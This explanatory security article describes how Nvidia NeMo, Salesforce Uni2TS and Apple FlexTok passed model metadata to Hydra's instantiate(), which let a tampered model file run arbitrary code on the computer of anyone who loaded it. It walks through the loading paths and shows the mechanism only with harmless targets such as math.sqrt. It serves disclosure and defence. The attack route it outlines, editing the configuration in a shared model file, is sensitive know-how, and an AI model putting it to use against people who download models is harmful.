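# Code execution through model metadata in Nvidia NeMo, Salesforce Uni2TS and Apple FlexTok

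## What a model file contains and why loading one can run code

On 13 January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a flaw shared by three open-source Python libraries for loading AI models: NeMo, from Nvidia; Uni2TS, from Salesforce; and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Each library passed settings distributed with a model to a function that calls whatever Python object the settings name, so an attacker who altered the settings could run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. This is usually called remote code execution because the code comes from elsewhere. The attacker doesn't have to connect to the victim's machine, since the victim downloads and opens the file. As of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attack that used the flaws. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the subject, since it credits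 the discovery to Prisma AIRS, a product it sells for checking AI models. But Nvidia and Salesforce both acknowledged the problem, and the developers of all three libraries changed their code.

NeMo, which Nvidia has developed since 2019, is a framework for building many kinds of AI models. Uni2TS supports Moirai (Unit 42 writes "Morai"), a family of Salesforce models that forecast time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as hourly electricity demand. FlexTok converts images into a form that AI models can process, and back. All three build on PyTorch, one of the most widely used open-source libraries for machine learning.

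### Weights, settings and sometimes code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers. Training sets the values of its weights, and a model file lays these out in large arrays that programmers call tensors. The arrays alone do not determine what to compute with them. A program also has to know how many layers the model has, how wide each layer is and which mathematical function sits between them. These facts make up the model metadata, usually a small text file next to the weights, though some formats pack both into one file. For an imaginary language model it might read:

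```json
{"num_layers": 12, "hidden_size": 768, "activation": "gelu"}
```

The metadata looks like a filled-in form, and most loading libraries treat it as one. Some models also include Python code that defines a model design the loading library does not already include.

Most people get such files from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can publish or download models. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) put the number of models there at over 2.1 million in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Each model has its own repository, a folder with a version history. Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub, scans uploads.

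A loading library turns downloaded model files into a working model. Hugging Face's Transformers is a typical one, and the user needs only one line of code to call its `from_pretrained()` function. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the steps that follow. The library fetches the configuration and the weights, picks the Python class that matches the configuration, and uses that class to build a model of the right shape with random weights. It then replaces these with the trained weights from their file.

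To load a model that needs its own Python code, the user has to add the argument `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face tells users to take extra care with such models and to pin them to a fixed revision, so that the code cannot change after they have looked at it. Users are not asked to approve settings in the same way, because settings are supposed to be inert. According to Unit 42, this is true of models that use Hugging Face's core libraries, where the configuration contains only simple values such as numbers and strings, and the library passes them to a fixed set of classes.

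Developers of research libraries often want a configuration to record which parts of a model to build as well as how large to make them, because the parts are interchangeable and each takes its own arguments. NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok all did this with the `instantiate()` function from Hydra, Meta's open-source library for configuring programs. The function finds the Python object named in a configuration and calls it, so the configuration can cause code to run. Unit 42 writes that, before the disclosure, nothing indicated to users of the three libraries that they should load files only from sources they trusted.

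### Why a pickle file runs code

People who work with models already knew that loading a file of weights could run code. By default, PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects.

A pickle file is in effect a short program for rebuilding an object. For example, to save the complex number 3+4j, Python writes the name of its built-in type `complex` and the arguments 3.0 and 4.0. To load the number, Python looks up `complex` by name and calls it with those arguments. The same method works for many kinds of objects, including instances of classes that programmers define themselves. People like pickle because of this range, since JSON, the plain text format in the example above, can by default represent only a few basic types.

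A pickle file can name any callable, which is Python's term for anything it can call, such as a class or a function, and the default loader will import it. Some of the functions available on an ordinary computer can delete files or start other programs. Because pickle stores functions by name, an attacker can use code already on the victim's machine and doesn't need to put a long program in the file. Python's *pickle*, the module's official documentation, warns readers never to unpickle data from an untrusted source and shows how a few characters of pickle data can make the computer run a system command on loading. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* similarly advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust.

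Hydra's `instantiate()` also takes a name and some arguments from stored data, then calls the named function or class with those arguments.

### Loading weights only

PyTorch's developers responded by restricting what a pickle file can call. Their loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` option that limits the loader to an allowlist of functions and classes. The list contains only what the loader needs to rebuild tensors and some basic types, and the loader can't import anything else while it reads the file. Users can add names to the list.

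For years the option was off unless the user turned it on. PyTorch's developers called that default "inherently unsafe" in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to programmers whose code would break when the default changed. They had warned of the change since version 2.4, and they turned the option on by default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January 2025. The restriction had been the default for less than three months when Palo Alto Networks contacted the three vendors that April.

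Weights-only loading is a real improvement, but it doesn't remove every risk. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) warns that a file loaded this way can still crash or stall the program, and that a malicious one might corrupt the computer's memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, records a case from January 2026 in which a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code even with the restriction on. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. Users in a hurry may also turn the restriction off without considering whether they trust the file's source. When the loader refuses a file, its error message explains that turning the restriction off will probably make the file load, and only then adds that users should do this only if they trust the source.

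### What safetensors guarantees

Hugging Face took the other route and designed a format that has no instructions in it. Safetensors, which the company introduced in 2022, stores weights as plain data. A file begins with a number that gives the length of the header. The header follows, as JSON text, and after it come the raw bytes of the weights. For a file with a single small tensor the header could look like this:

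```json
{"__metadata__": {"note": "any text may stand here"},
 "layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
```

The second entry describes a two-by-three grid of 16-bit numbers. Six numbers at two bytes each take up twelve bytes, so the loader reads bytes 0 to 12 of the data and arranges the numbers in that grid. It does this without looking up any function by name. The header may not exceed 100 MB, which keeps a malformed file from filling the computer's memory.

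Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library, and Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported the results in May 2023 in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. According to the summary in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, they found no critical flaw that led to code execution. They did find that the library accepted some polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, and its developers fixed this. The summary also notes that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. The 2026 disclosure does not contradict the audit, because the flaws were in the three libraries and in how they used Hydra, while the safetensors parser worked correctly.

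PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the project's page at the foundation that now hosts it, states, "Loading a Safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code on your machine." This is correct when read strictly, as a guarantee about parsing one file. The parser takes in bytes and returns tensors and text, and it does not act on anything the text contains.

The guarantee covers only the parsing of the file. The `__metadata__` block may hold free text, and the format description on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, requires only that every value be a string. That string can be the name of a Python function. If the library that requested the text then passes it to something that looks up functions by name and calls them, code runs, and the file format cannot prevent this. FlexTok could read its settings from this block. Uni2TS read its settings from `config.json`, a separate file in the same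 repository that the format does not govern. Both libraries worked only with safetensors, so their users had followed the security advice of the preceding years.

JSON has the same limit. Python's developers write that reading untrusted JSON "does not in itself create an arbitrary code execution vulnerability", but a program may still create one by how it uses the data.

Digregorio and colleagues made a more general version of this point four months before Unit 42 published. They classified ways of sharing a model first by whether the file represents the model as code, as pickle does, or as data, as JSON does. They also considered whether the file can restore the complete model or only its weights, in which case the user has to supply the model's definition from elsewhere. A data format can still be unsafe, although people tend to focus on the first property and conclude otherwise. A file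 that restores a complete model has to specify which components to build, and a loader that follows those specifications can do harm even if they are all plain text. The researchers examined mechanisms presented as both secure and able to restore complete models, and found six previously unknown flaws that allowed code execution. They concluded that the file format cannot guarantee safe loading. Safetensors avoids the problem by restoring only weights, so the description of the model has to come from elsewhere. Uni2TS and FlexTok supplied it in their configurations.

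### How common each format is

In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Hugging Face calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on its Hub, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that 6.6 per cent of models use it. Most likely, "default" refers to the preferred format of current tools, while the percentage covers a large stock of models, many of them presumably old or hardly used. Hugging Face also says that "tens of thousands of models" use safetensors, which would be less than five per cent of the 2.1 million on the Hub.

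Popular models give a better idea of what people load. *PickleBall* (2025), which followed repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month up to March 2025, found that pickle files were still common and that their monthly downloads were rising. One reason is that people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 9.3 per cent still relied on pickle. Pickle has therefore become the exception among new and popular models, but this does not reduce the risk from metadata.

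### From private warning to public record

Palo Alto Networks first notified the vendors about nine months before publication, and CVEs were assigned in that time. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one security flaw, made up of a year and a number, that vendors, scanners and system administrators can all use to refer to the same flaw. Its record describes the flaw and usually gives the affected versions, links to further information and a severity score. Nvidia's record, which Vulners' *CVE-2025-23304* reproduces, attributes the NeMo flaw to `.nemo` files with "maliciously crafted metadata".

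| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks notifies all the vendors |
| June 2025 | The researchers behind FlexTok change their code |
| 31 July 2025 | Salesforce deploys its fix for Uni2TS |
| 13 August 2025 | Nvidia publishes CVE-2025-23304 for NeMo, which version 2.3.2 fixes |
| 9 January 2026 | Salesforce publishes CVE-2026-22584 for Uni2TS |
| 13 January 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its account of all three flaws |
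| 21 August 2026 | CVE-2026-68508 appears for Hydra itself, which version 1.3.4 fixes |

Salesforce's CVE for Uni2TS came more than five months after its fix, and Unit 42 mentions no CVE for FlexTok. Many organisations decide what to update by watching for new CVEs, so they would have learned about the Uni2TS flaw late and may never have learned about the one in FlexTok.

The last entry in the table shifts some of the responsibility to Hydra itself. In January, the flaw was attributed to three libraries' careless use of Hydra. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, locates it in Hydra's `instantiate()` function and lists model loaders among the programs that an attacker could reach through it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) adds that Hydra is not a network service, and that an attack works only if another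 program loads untrusted settings and passes them to Hydra.

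## How Hydra turns a line of configuration into a function call

Researchers who develop AI models often run one program many times with small changes, for example to compare two designs for a layer or two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Hydra lets them write a small file for each option and name the one they want when they start the program, instead of editing the program before each run or keeping many nearly identical settings files. In the example in Hydra's *Getting started*, typing `db=postgresql` replaces all the settings of one database with those of another. If the user lists several options, Hydra runs the program once for each. The project is named for this ability to run many similar jobs at once.

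Omry Yadan started Hydra in 2019 while working at Facebook, now Meta, and recounts its history in *Hydra's next chapter* (2026). More than 40,000 public GitHub repositories now depend directly on Hydra. Yadan left the company at the end of 2021 and a small team maintained the project, but its members gradually moved on and development slowed while the number of users kept growing. In August 2026 Yadan announced that Meta had transferred Hydra to him.

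Changing a number between runs is easy with any settings file. Changing a part is harder, because each optimizer or layer design is a separate piece of Python code, and something has to connect the word in the file to the right piece. A programmer can write a chain of conditions (if the setting is "adam", build the Adam optimizer, and so on), but then every new option needs another line. With `instantiate()` the setting contains the Python name of the class itself:

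```yaml
optimizer:
  _target_: torch.optim.Adam
  lr: 0.001
```

`lr` is the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. To try another optimizer, the researcher changes the name after `_target_` without changing the program. The program can even use a class written after the program was. *Config files*, a lesson on configuring machine-learning programs, calls `instantiate()` an "awesome feature" and has students build this same Adam optimizer from a file.

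### From a name to a result

Python's standard library includes a class for exact fractions. This configuration describes three quarters:

```yaml
_target_: fractions.Fraction
numerator: 3
denominator: 4
```

Hydra's documentation for version 1.3 explains how `instantiate()` handles such an entry:

1. Hydra reads the text stored under `_target_`.
2. It looks for a module, which is a unit of Python code, whose name matches the first part of that text. It imports the module and looks inside it for an object that matches the rest. In this case it finds the module `fractions` and, within it, the class `Fraction`.
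3. It goes through the remaining entries. If one of them has a target of its own, Hydra builds that one first and puts the result in its place.
4. It calls the object it found and passes the entries as named arguments, as if a programmer had typed `Fraction(numerator=3, denominator=4)`.
5. It returns the result of the call, the fraction 3/4.

The next configuration names Python's square-root function:

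```yaml
_target_: math.sqrt
_args_: [9]
```

The key `_args_` holds arguments that Hydra passes by position, as `math.sqrt` requires. Hydra follows the same procedure as before, although `math.sqrt` is a function and returns an ordinary number, 3.0. Python uses the same syntax to call a function as to create an instance of a class, and `instantiate()` only needs something that Python can call.

Step 3 lets one configuration describe a whole structure. The example in Hydra's documentation is a trainer that contains an optimizer and a dataset, all built by a single call. The same thing works with the two harmless objects above:

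```yaml
_target_: fractions.Fraction
numerator:
  _target_: math.sqrt
  _args_: [6.25]
```

Hydra first computes the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, and then passes that to `Fraction`, which returns 5/2. The configuration is therefore a very small program, because it specifies two calls and uses the result of the first in the second. Anyone who checks a configuration has to check every level. A reviewer who looked only at the first target here would see `Fraction` and miss the square root function nested inside it.

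The program that calls `instantiate()` can add arguments or replace those in the file. For example, an optimizer needs the weights of the model it will adjust, and the program supplies them in the call. Since version 1.1, the program can also replace the outermost target, according to the release notes in *1.1.0.rc1 (2021-05-13)* (2021). A cautious developer could therefore set the outer class in code, but nested entries in the file could still name other objects unless the developer also turned off nested building.

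The function accepts an ordinary Python dictionary, a set of keys with values, which is what most Python programs turn JSON into. A library can therefore read a model's metadata itself and pass it to Hydra without using a Hydra configuration file.

### The assumption that only classes would come back

NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok used `instantiate()` only to build their own classes from simple stored arguments. Unit 42 concludes that their developers appear to have overlooked that the function accepts any callable. The developers expected the name of a component from their own library, but Hydra did not check for this before version 1.3.4, and neither did the three libraries until their developers fixed them.

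Python's standard library, which comes with every Python installation, includes functions that run any text they receive as Python code and others that start a program or pass a command to the operating system. Hydra could import these the same way as `math.sqrt`, and the configuration also supplied their arguments. So whoever wrote the configuration chose what ran on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. The function runs inside the program that loaded the settings, with that program's permissions. NVD lists reading or changing files and credentials among the consequences.

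The name `instantiate()` may have contributed to the mistake, because in programming, to instantiate means to create an object from a class. Hydra offers the same function under a second name, `call()`, and its developers recommend `instantiate()` for creating objects and `call()` for invoking functions. This is only advice about style, though a reader could easily take it for a rule that the software enforces.

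Checking that the target is a class would not have been enough either. Hydra's separate lookup function, `get_class()`, fails if a name refers to anything else. But creating an instance also runs code, and some standard library classes start another program when instantiated. The libraries also needed to check which objects a configuration could name.

In most research this problem does not arise, because the person who writes the configuration also runs the program and could put any code they liked in it anyway. The risk comes from configurations written by someone else. Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist*, written for version 1.4, justifies new restrictions by noting that configurations sometimes come bundled with packages, models, checkpoints (saved states of a model) or other downloads. A stranger who wrote such a configuration can use it to take control of the user's computer.

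Developers have also copied the design. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for adapting language models, has an `instantiate()` function based on Hydra's, but it reads the name from a key called `_component_`. Megatron Bridge, another Nvidia library, has a function, documented in Nvidia's *bridge.utils.instantiate_utils*, that finds an object by its dotted name, imports modules as necessary and handles nested entries in much the same way. The risk in either library depends on whether an outsider can write the configuration. A fix to Hydra does not automatically protect a library that has its own version of the function.

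### Where the danger lies, compared with pickle

Like a pickle file, a Hydra configuration names something to call. Python's pickle loader makes the call while reading the file, whereas Hydra makes it only when a program passes the configuration's contents to `instantiate()`. Opening the configuration in a text editor or reading it with a JSON parser does not trigger the call.

The familiar advice to switch to a safer file reader is good practice, but it would not have prevented the flaws in the three libraries. OpenStack's *Avoid dangerous file parsing and object serialization libraries*, security guidance from an open-source cloud-computing project, lists pickle alongside PyYAML, a Python library that reads the YAML format used in the examples above. It groups them because by default they "do not provide strong separation of data and code", and it notes that many such libraries offer a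 safer way to read files. But even the safest reader correctly returns `math.sqrt` as text, and Hydra looks the name up after the reader has finished.

### Code injection and unsafe reflection

Hydra's CVE record assigns the flaw to two classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. Unlike a CVE number, a CWE number identifies a type of mistake that many products share.

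CWE-94, code injection ("Improper Control of Generation of Code"), covers programs that let outside input become part of the code they run. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes an example in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where a conversion function took a string from a model checkpoint and used it to execute Python code without properly validating it.

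CWE-470 is unsafe reflection. Reflection is a program's ability to find and use its own parts by name while it runs, and step 2 of `instantiate()` is a typical case. MITRE's *Use of Externally-Controlled Input to Select Classes or Code ('Unsafe Reflection')* defines the weakness as letting outside input select classes or code without sufficiently preventing it from selecting improper ones. The longer description reproduced in University of Bamberg's *CWE-470* adds that an attacker could use this to send the program down paths its developer never intended, for example around a permission check. It uses the phrase "doomsday scenario" only for cases in which the attacker can also upload files. With Hydra, an attacker doesn't need to upload extra program files, because the standard library already contains what the attack requires.

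"Unsafe reflection" describes the mistake more exactly than "code injection", because Hydra looks up a name from the configuration and calls what it finds. It does not itself treat the configuration as Python source code. An attacker could still use this to inject code, since the configuration could name a function that runs text as code and also supply the text.

Reviewers commonly look for code injection by searching a program for calls to the few functions that execute text. That search could easily miss the flaw in these libraries, because the dangerous name would appear only in an attacker's model and not in the library's source. A reviewer also has to find where the program turns a string into an object and calls it, and who controls that string. A developer can fix ordinary code injection by removing a needless call that executes text, but Hydra's users want it to look up names, so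 the developer has to limit which names Hydra will accept.

### When the documentation began to warn

Hydra's early documentation was narrower than later versions. Hydra's *Creating objects*, from version 0.11, used the key `class` to hold the name, and its examples covered only classes, one for each of two databases. Version 1.0 replaced the key with `_target_`. Hydra's *Object instantiation changes* gives convenience as the reason, since the new layout removed a level of nesting and users had less to type.

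From then on, functions were openly part of the design. The documentation for version 1.0 lists "functions, static functions, class methods and objects" among the things Hydra can call, and it presents `call()` as the main name and `instantiate()` as the alias. The pages for versions 1.1 and 1.2 make `instantiate()` the main name but still list functions, and they explain how to name Python's built-in functions, using `len()` as the example. None of the three pages has a security warning. The page for version 1.2 still had none in September 2026, and people who use an old release are likely to read that release's page.

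A developer who read the documentation carefully could have learned that a configuration might name any function, but the documentation did not explain what this meant for a configuration from a stranger. Unit 42 dates NeMo's flaw to 2020 or earlier, well before any warning appeared.

Hydra's developers added a warning after Palo Alto Networks' researchers first identified the flaws, according to Unit 42. By 4 November 2025, a preview of the documentation for Hydra's development version contained the warning that a configuration could run arbitrary code and that readers should use the function only with configurations they trusted. The developers therefore most likely added it in 2025, about five years after the documentation first covered functions. The slow pace of development after 2021 may help explain the delay, although Yadan does not make that connection.

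The stable version's page now has a warning too. Its current wording must be newer than Unit 42's article, because it mentions release 1.3.4, which did not yet exist in January 2026. For version 1.4, the developers have added a security section, where they write that Hydra's targets "select Python code to execute". Hydra's *Execution whitelist* goes further and explains whom the user must trust in each version. In version 1.3, the configuration must be trusted, even with the list of forbidden targets that release 1.3.4 introduced.

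## How a stored setting reached Hydra in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

People who loaded a NeMo, Uni2TS or FlexTok model usually had no reason to think about Hydra, because they called an ordinary loading function, often with the name of a model on the Hugging Face Hub, and the library passed the downloaded settings to `instantiate()`. In NeMo, the settings could replace the whole model with any callable. Uni2TS sent only one setting in eight to Hydra. FlexTok could read its settings from inside a safetensors file. Unit 42 tested the flaws with working demonstrations, and the examples it published for NeMo and Uni2TS only print "Hello world".

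### NeMo: settings packed with the weights

A NeMo model usually comes as one file with the ending `.nemo`. Nvidia's *Checkpoint Formats* describes this as a standard TAR archive, a common way of packing several files into one. It holds the settings as YAML text, the weights, and other files that the model needs, such as a vocabulary. The archive of an imaginary speech model might contain:

```text
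model_config.yaml     the settings
model_weights.ckpt    the weights
tokenizer.model       the vocabulary
```

Unit 42 gives the weights file the ending `.pt` where Nvidia has `.ckpt`, but programmers use both endings for PyTorch's pickle-based format.

Nvidia shows users how to unpack an archive, edit its contents and repack it with a handful of commands, for example to swap the vocabulary or change a setting. An attacker could do the same to somebody else's popular model, changing a few lines of YAML and leaving the weights unchanged.

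A NeMo user who did open the settings file would not have found class names in it suspicious, because people who use the library routinely work with long YAML files. Nvidia's *NeMo Models* explains that researchers can configure everything in NeMo through Hydra, and that every example file has sections for the trainer, experiment management and the model. The model section always covers the training, validation and test data as well as the optimizer.

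NeMo has two main loading functions. `restore_from()` opens a `.nemo` file that is already on the user's disk, and `from_pretrained()` takes a model's name and downloads it first. Hugging Face hosts a copy of NeMo's source code from about 2023, before the repair. In that copy, `from_pretrained()` fetches the `.nemo` file from the Hugging Face Hub if the name contains a slash, as names on the Hub do, and otherwise looks in Nvidia's own catalogue. It then calls `restore_from()` on the downloaded file, so downloading a model by hand and opening it with `restore_from()` gave no protection.

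According to a comment in that code, the source "can be any public repository, even external to Nvidia", so that people can freely run models that outsiders contribute. NeMo's developers therefore knew that strangers would write some of these files. A list in NeMo's own code could supply the right class to start from for a model from Nvidia's catalogue. There was no such list for models from the Hub, and according to another comment, NeMo relied on the target in the settings to find the correct class, even though somebody outside Nvidia might have written those settings.

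From there, loading went as follows:

1. `restore_from()` opened the archive and read `model_config.yaml`.
2. The settings went, through several layers of code, to a function called `from_config_dict()`. All NeMo models inherit this function from a shared parent class.
3. `from_config_dict()` looked at which keys the settings contained. If it found `_target_`, it passed the settings to Hydra's `instantiate()`. It did the same for an older layout that kept the target and its parameters apart. In the remaining cases NeMo looked up the class itself.
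4. Whatever Hydra returned became the model. NeMo attached the settings to it, if it did not already have them, and handed it back so that the weights could go in.

Unit 42 found no sanitisation of the metadata before the call in step 3. Whoever wrote the file chose the target and its arguments, and their choice of keys also determined whether Hydra would handle the settings at all.

The order of these steps matters as much as the missing check. Hydra called the target before the model class began to initialise, because with a genuine model that call is what starts the initialisation. Any check inside the model class would have run too late, or not at all if the target was something else. With the harmless target from the previous section, `math.sqrt` with the argument 9, Hydra would compute 3.0. NeMo would then try to attach the settings to that number, which Python does not allow, and loading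 would stop with an error after the function had already run. A harmful function could likewise do its damage before loading failed, and the user, seeing what looks like a broken model, might well delete it and try another without suspecting anything.

Code execution did not depend on the model's weights. The same source code has a function, `from_config_file()`, that builds an untrained model from a YAML file alone and leads to the same call. Someone who accepted only a settings file from a stranger, perhaps to train a model of the same design on their own data, took the same risk as someone who downloaded the complete model.

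Two existing options of `restore_from()` could have helped a careful user. One returns the settings without building the model, so the user can read them first. The other loads the user's own settings file instead of the one in the archive. NeMo's developers offered both for convenience, and few people would have thought to use them for safety without a warning.

Unit 42 believes that the flaw had existed since at least 2020, which is most of the library's history, and Nvidia lists all versions before 2.3.2 as affected. Nvidia's CVE record describes code injection in the "model loading component" but classifies the weakness as path traversal, a mistake that lets outside input reach files beyond the folder a program should stay in. Neither the record's description nor Unit 42's account fits that class, so the label is probably an error. It could mislead anyone who searches vulnerability databases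 by type of weakness for similar cases.

It is less clear whether a second Nvidia format, `.qnemo`, had the same problem. These files hold quantized models, whose weights take up less memory because each number is stored less precisely. Unit 42 describes them as archives with the same `model_config.yaml` and safetensors weights, but the example in Nvidia's 2024 documentation has a `config.json` instead of `model_config.yaml`. Nvidia mentions only `.nemo` files in its CVE record.

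### The guarded file next to the unguarded one

The weights file in a `.nemo` archive may contain pickle data, a known security risk. According to Unit 42, PyTorch's allowlist should prevent that data from running arbitrary code. For example, PyTorch would not load a weights file that referenced `math.sqrt`, because rebuilding tensors doesn't require that function. No comparable check applied to `model_config.yaml` in the same archive, so if that file referenced `math.sqrt`, Hydra would call it.

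This contrast holds for recent installations but much less for earlier ones. Before January 2025, PyTorch applied the allowlist only if the program loading the file enabled it. For most of the time since 2020, the weights in a `.nemo` file may therefore have been about as dangerous as the settings, and an attacker would hardly have needed Hydra.

A separate NeMo flaw, made public on the same day as the metadata flaw, is another reason for caution about the guard. OSV's *CVE-2025-23303* (2025) attributes it to deserialization of untrusted data, which means rebuilding objects from a stored form without making sure that this is safe. Loading a pickle file is the standard example in Python. The entry doesn't name the component, so it's unclear whether the flaw was a way past the allowlist, a place where NeMo didn't use it, or something unrelated to weights.

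### Uni2TS: one setting out of eight

Uni2TS began as the code for a research paper, *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (Woo et al., 2024). Woo and colleagues wanted a single model that could forecast many kinds of time series, including ones absent from its training data. They trained the model, Moirai, on more than 27 billion observations from nine domains. Without further training, it matched or outperformed models trained on the datasets being forecast. They published the library, data and weights for others to build on.

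A forecast is more useful if it comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Moirai therefore produces a probability distribution over possible future values, and it builds this by mixing several simpler distributions. Researchers may want to try other mixtures, so the choice belongs in the settings. A `config.json` file for one Moirai model on Hugging Face has eight settings. Seven hold plain values, such as the number of layers (12) and the maximum length of a sequence (512). The eighth, `distr_output`, describes the mixture. With only one of its four components, it looks like this:

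```json
{"num_layers": 12,
 "distr_output": {
   "_target_": "uni2ts.distribution.mixture.MixtureOutput",
   "components": [
     {"_target_": "uni2ts.distribution.log_normal.LogNormalOutput"}
   ]}}
```

The outer target is a class for mixtures, and the inner one is a class for the log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that are always positive. The complete file contains five targets, all of them Uni2TS classes. This is a legitimate use of Hydra. The developers wanted it because the setting has to describe a structure whose parts can vary in kind and number, which a plain number or word can't easily do.

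The settings reached Hydra through Hugging Face's own software. In Python, a mixin is a class designed to add functions to other classes. Hugging Face's *Mixins & serialization methods* describes `PyTorchModelHubMixin`, which lets a developer's model class upload models to the Hub and download them again. When a user saves a model, the mixin writes the arguments that created it to `config.json`. When somebody loads the model, the mixin reads those arguments and passes them to the class. In the documentation's example, a model uploaded with a hidden size of 256 has the same hidden size when it is downloaded.

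This works without further help as long as JSON can represent the arguments. For other types, the developer can register a coder, which is a pair of functions. The encoder turns an argument into something that JSON can hold, and the decoder turns it back before it reaches the model class. Python's exact fractions make a simple example, because JSON has no type for them:

```python
class ScaledModel(nn.Module, PyTorchModelHubMixin,
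                  coders={Fraction: (str, Fraction)}):
    def __init__(self, scale: Fraction):
        ...
```

The third line declares that `scale` is a fraction, so the coder in the second line applies to it. The encoder `str` turns the fraction 3/4 into the text "3/4" on saving, and the decoder `Fraction` turns that text back into the fraction on loading. A stranger can put any text into `config.json`, but this decoder will either return a fraction or fail.

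Uni2TS registered a coder for `distr_output`, and its decoder passed the stored value to `hydra.utils.instantiate()`. The stored value therefore determined what kind of object to make, whereas the fraction decoder always makes the type that the developer wrote into the code. Hugging Face's documentation gives several uses for coders, including settings in the format of OmegaConf, the configuration library that Hydra builds on. The mechanism is not unsafe in itself, but a decoder is ordinary code that the mixin runs automatically on text from whoever published the model.

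`MoiraiModule.from_pretrained()` and the equivalent loading call for Moirai-MoE, a later model in the family, both led to this decoder. The mixin downloaded the repository's files, read `config.json`, and ran the decoder on `distr_output` before passing the results to the model class. As in NeMo, a check inside the model class would have come too late.

An attacker had less freedom here than in NeMo but could still run any code. The user's program fixed the outer class, `MoiraiModule`, and only one of the eight settings went to Hydra, but a single call to a function of the attacker's choice was enough. These limits make the flaw easier to overlook, because a reviewer who saw seven harmless settings and a fixed model class could reasonably have concluded that the file was only data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026) uses a standard name for this kind of attack, "Leverage Executable Code in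 Non-Executable Files".

### How Uni2TS moved its class names out of pickle

An early version of Moirai, copied on Hugging Face, has its weights in a 365 MB pickle-based file instead of safetensors. The Hub lists nine names that the pickle data would import. Five of them are the five classes that later appeared as targets in `config.json`, including the mixture and the log-normal distribution. Most of the others are standard parts of PyTorch and Python.

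A contributor with the username gorold then changed how people loaded the models. In *push with PyTorchMixin*, gorold added a safetensors file and a `config.json` to one Moirai repository. *Update README for PyTorchModelHubMixin*, also by gorold, switched the example code from loading a checkpoint to the new method.

Moving the weights to safetensors was the right choice by the standards of the time. Safetensors can't store class names as instructions, and the weights no longer needed pickle. But the program that rebuilt the model still needed the names of the distributions, so the same five names moved from the pickle file to the JSON file. With either file, a loader looked up each name and called what it found.

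The switch did not clearly make users less safe, because an attacker could also have run code through the old pickle files, at least for users without PyTorch's restriction. But it did reduce visibility. The Hub displays the names in a pickle file, and Unit 42 notes that Hugging Face did not make the contents of this metadata as easy to see. A user could still open `config.json`, but would have had to know that the names in it mattered.

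### FlexTok: settings inside a safetensors header

FlexTok also came out of research. Many image generators work with tokens, small units of data that represent an image in compressed form. Traditional methods lay the tokens out in a grid and use the same number for every image, however simple or crowded. FlexTok, introduced by Bachmann, Allardice and Mizrahi (2025), turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into an ordered sequence of 1 to 256 tokens. Because the tokens are in order, a user can cut the sequence short and still reconstruct an image from what remains.

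*FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025), the instructions that accompany one of the models, gives two ways to load it. The first is to call `FlexTokFromHub.from_pretrained()` with the model's name. FlexTok builds on the same Hugging Face mixin as Uni2TS and also takes its settings from `config.json`. JSON can represent lists and nested structures directly, so the library read the file into a dictionary and passed particular sections of it to `instantiate()`. Unit 42 describes no check between those two steps.

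The second way is for people who have downloaded the safetensors file themselves. FlexTok can read the settings from the `__metadata__` block in the file's header, so the user needs no separate configuration. FlexTok's developers put the whole description of the model in this block, but most safetensors files store very little there. In Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, the example header is from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and its block has a single entry that gives the format as "pt", for PyTorch.

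The safetensors format allows only strings as values in this block, but FlexTok's settings contain lists of parameters. The developers therefore wrote the settings as Python text and stored that text in the header. At load time, the safetensors library read the header and returned strings, which FlexTok converted back into structured settings with `ast.literal_eval()`, a function from Python's standard library.

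Despite its similar name, `ast.literal_eval()` is far more restricted than `eval()`, the standard function that evaluates any text as a Python expression. It parses the text as Python but accepts only literals, which are values written out in full, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries. Given the text `[3, 4]`, it returns a list of two numbers. Given `math.sqrt(9)`, it reports an error because the text contains a function call. `eval()` would have made the call if the program had already imported the `math` module.

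So this step did not let an attacker run arbitrary code, and the choice of the restricted function suggests that the developers had considered hostile text here. Unit 42 notes that suitable text can still make the function use up the computer's memory, occupy the processor for a long time or crash the program. These problems are minor compared with what the next step allowed.

The function checks whether the text itself contains a call. It has no reason to object to a string that happens to be the name of a function, since a string is a literal like any other. The following lines show the two steps with a harmless target:

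```python
text = "{'_target_': 'math.sqrt', '_args_': [9]}"
settings = ast.literal_eval(text)   # a dictionary; no square root yet
result = instantiate(settings)      # 3.0
```

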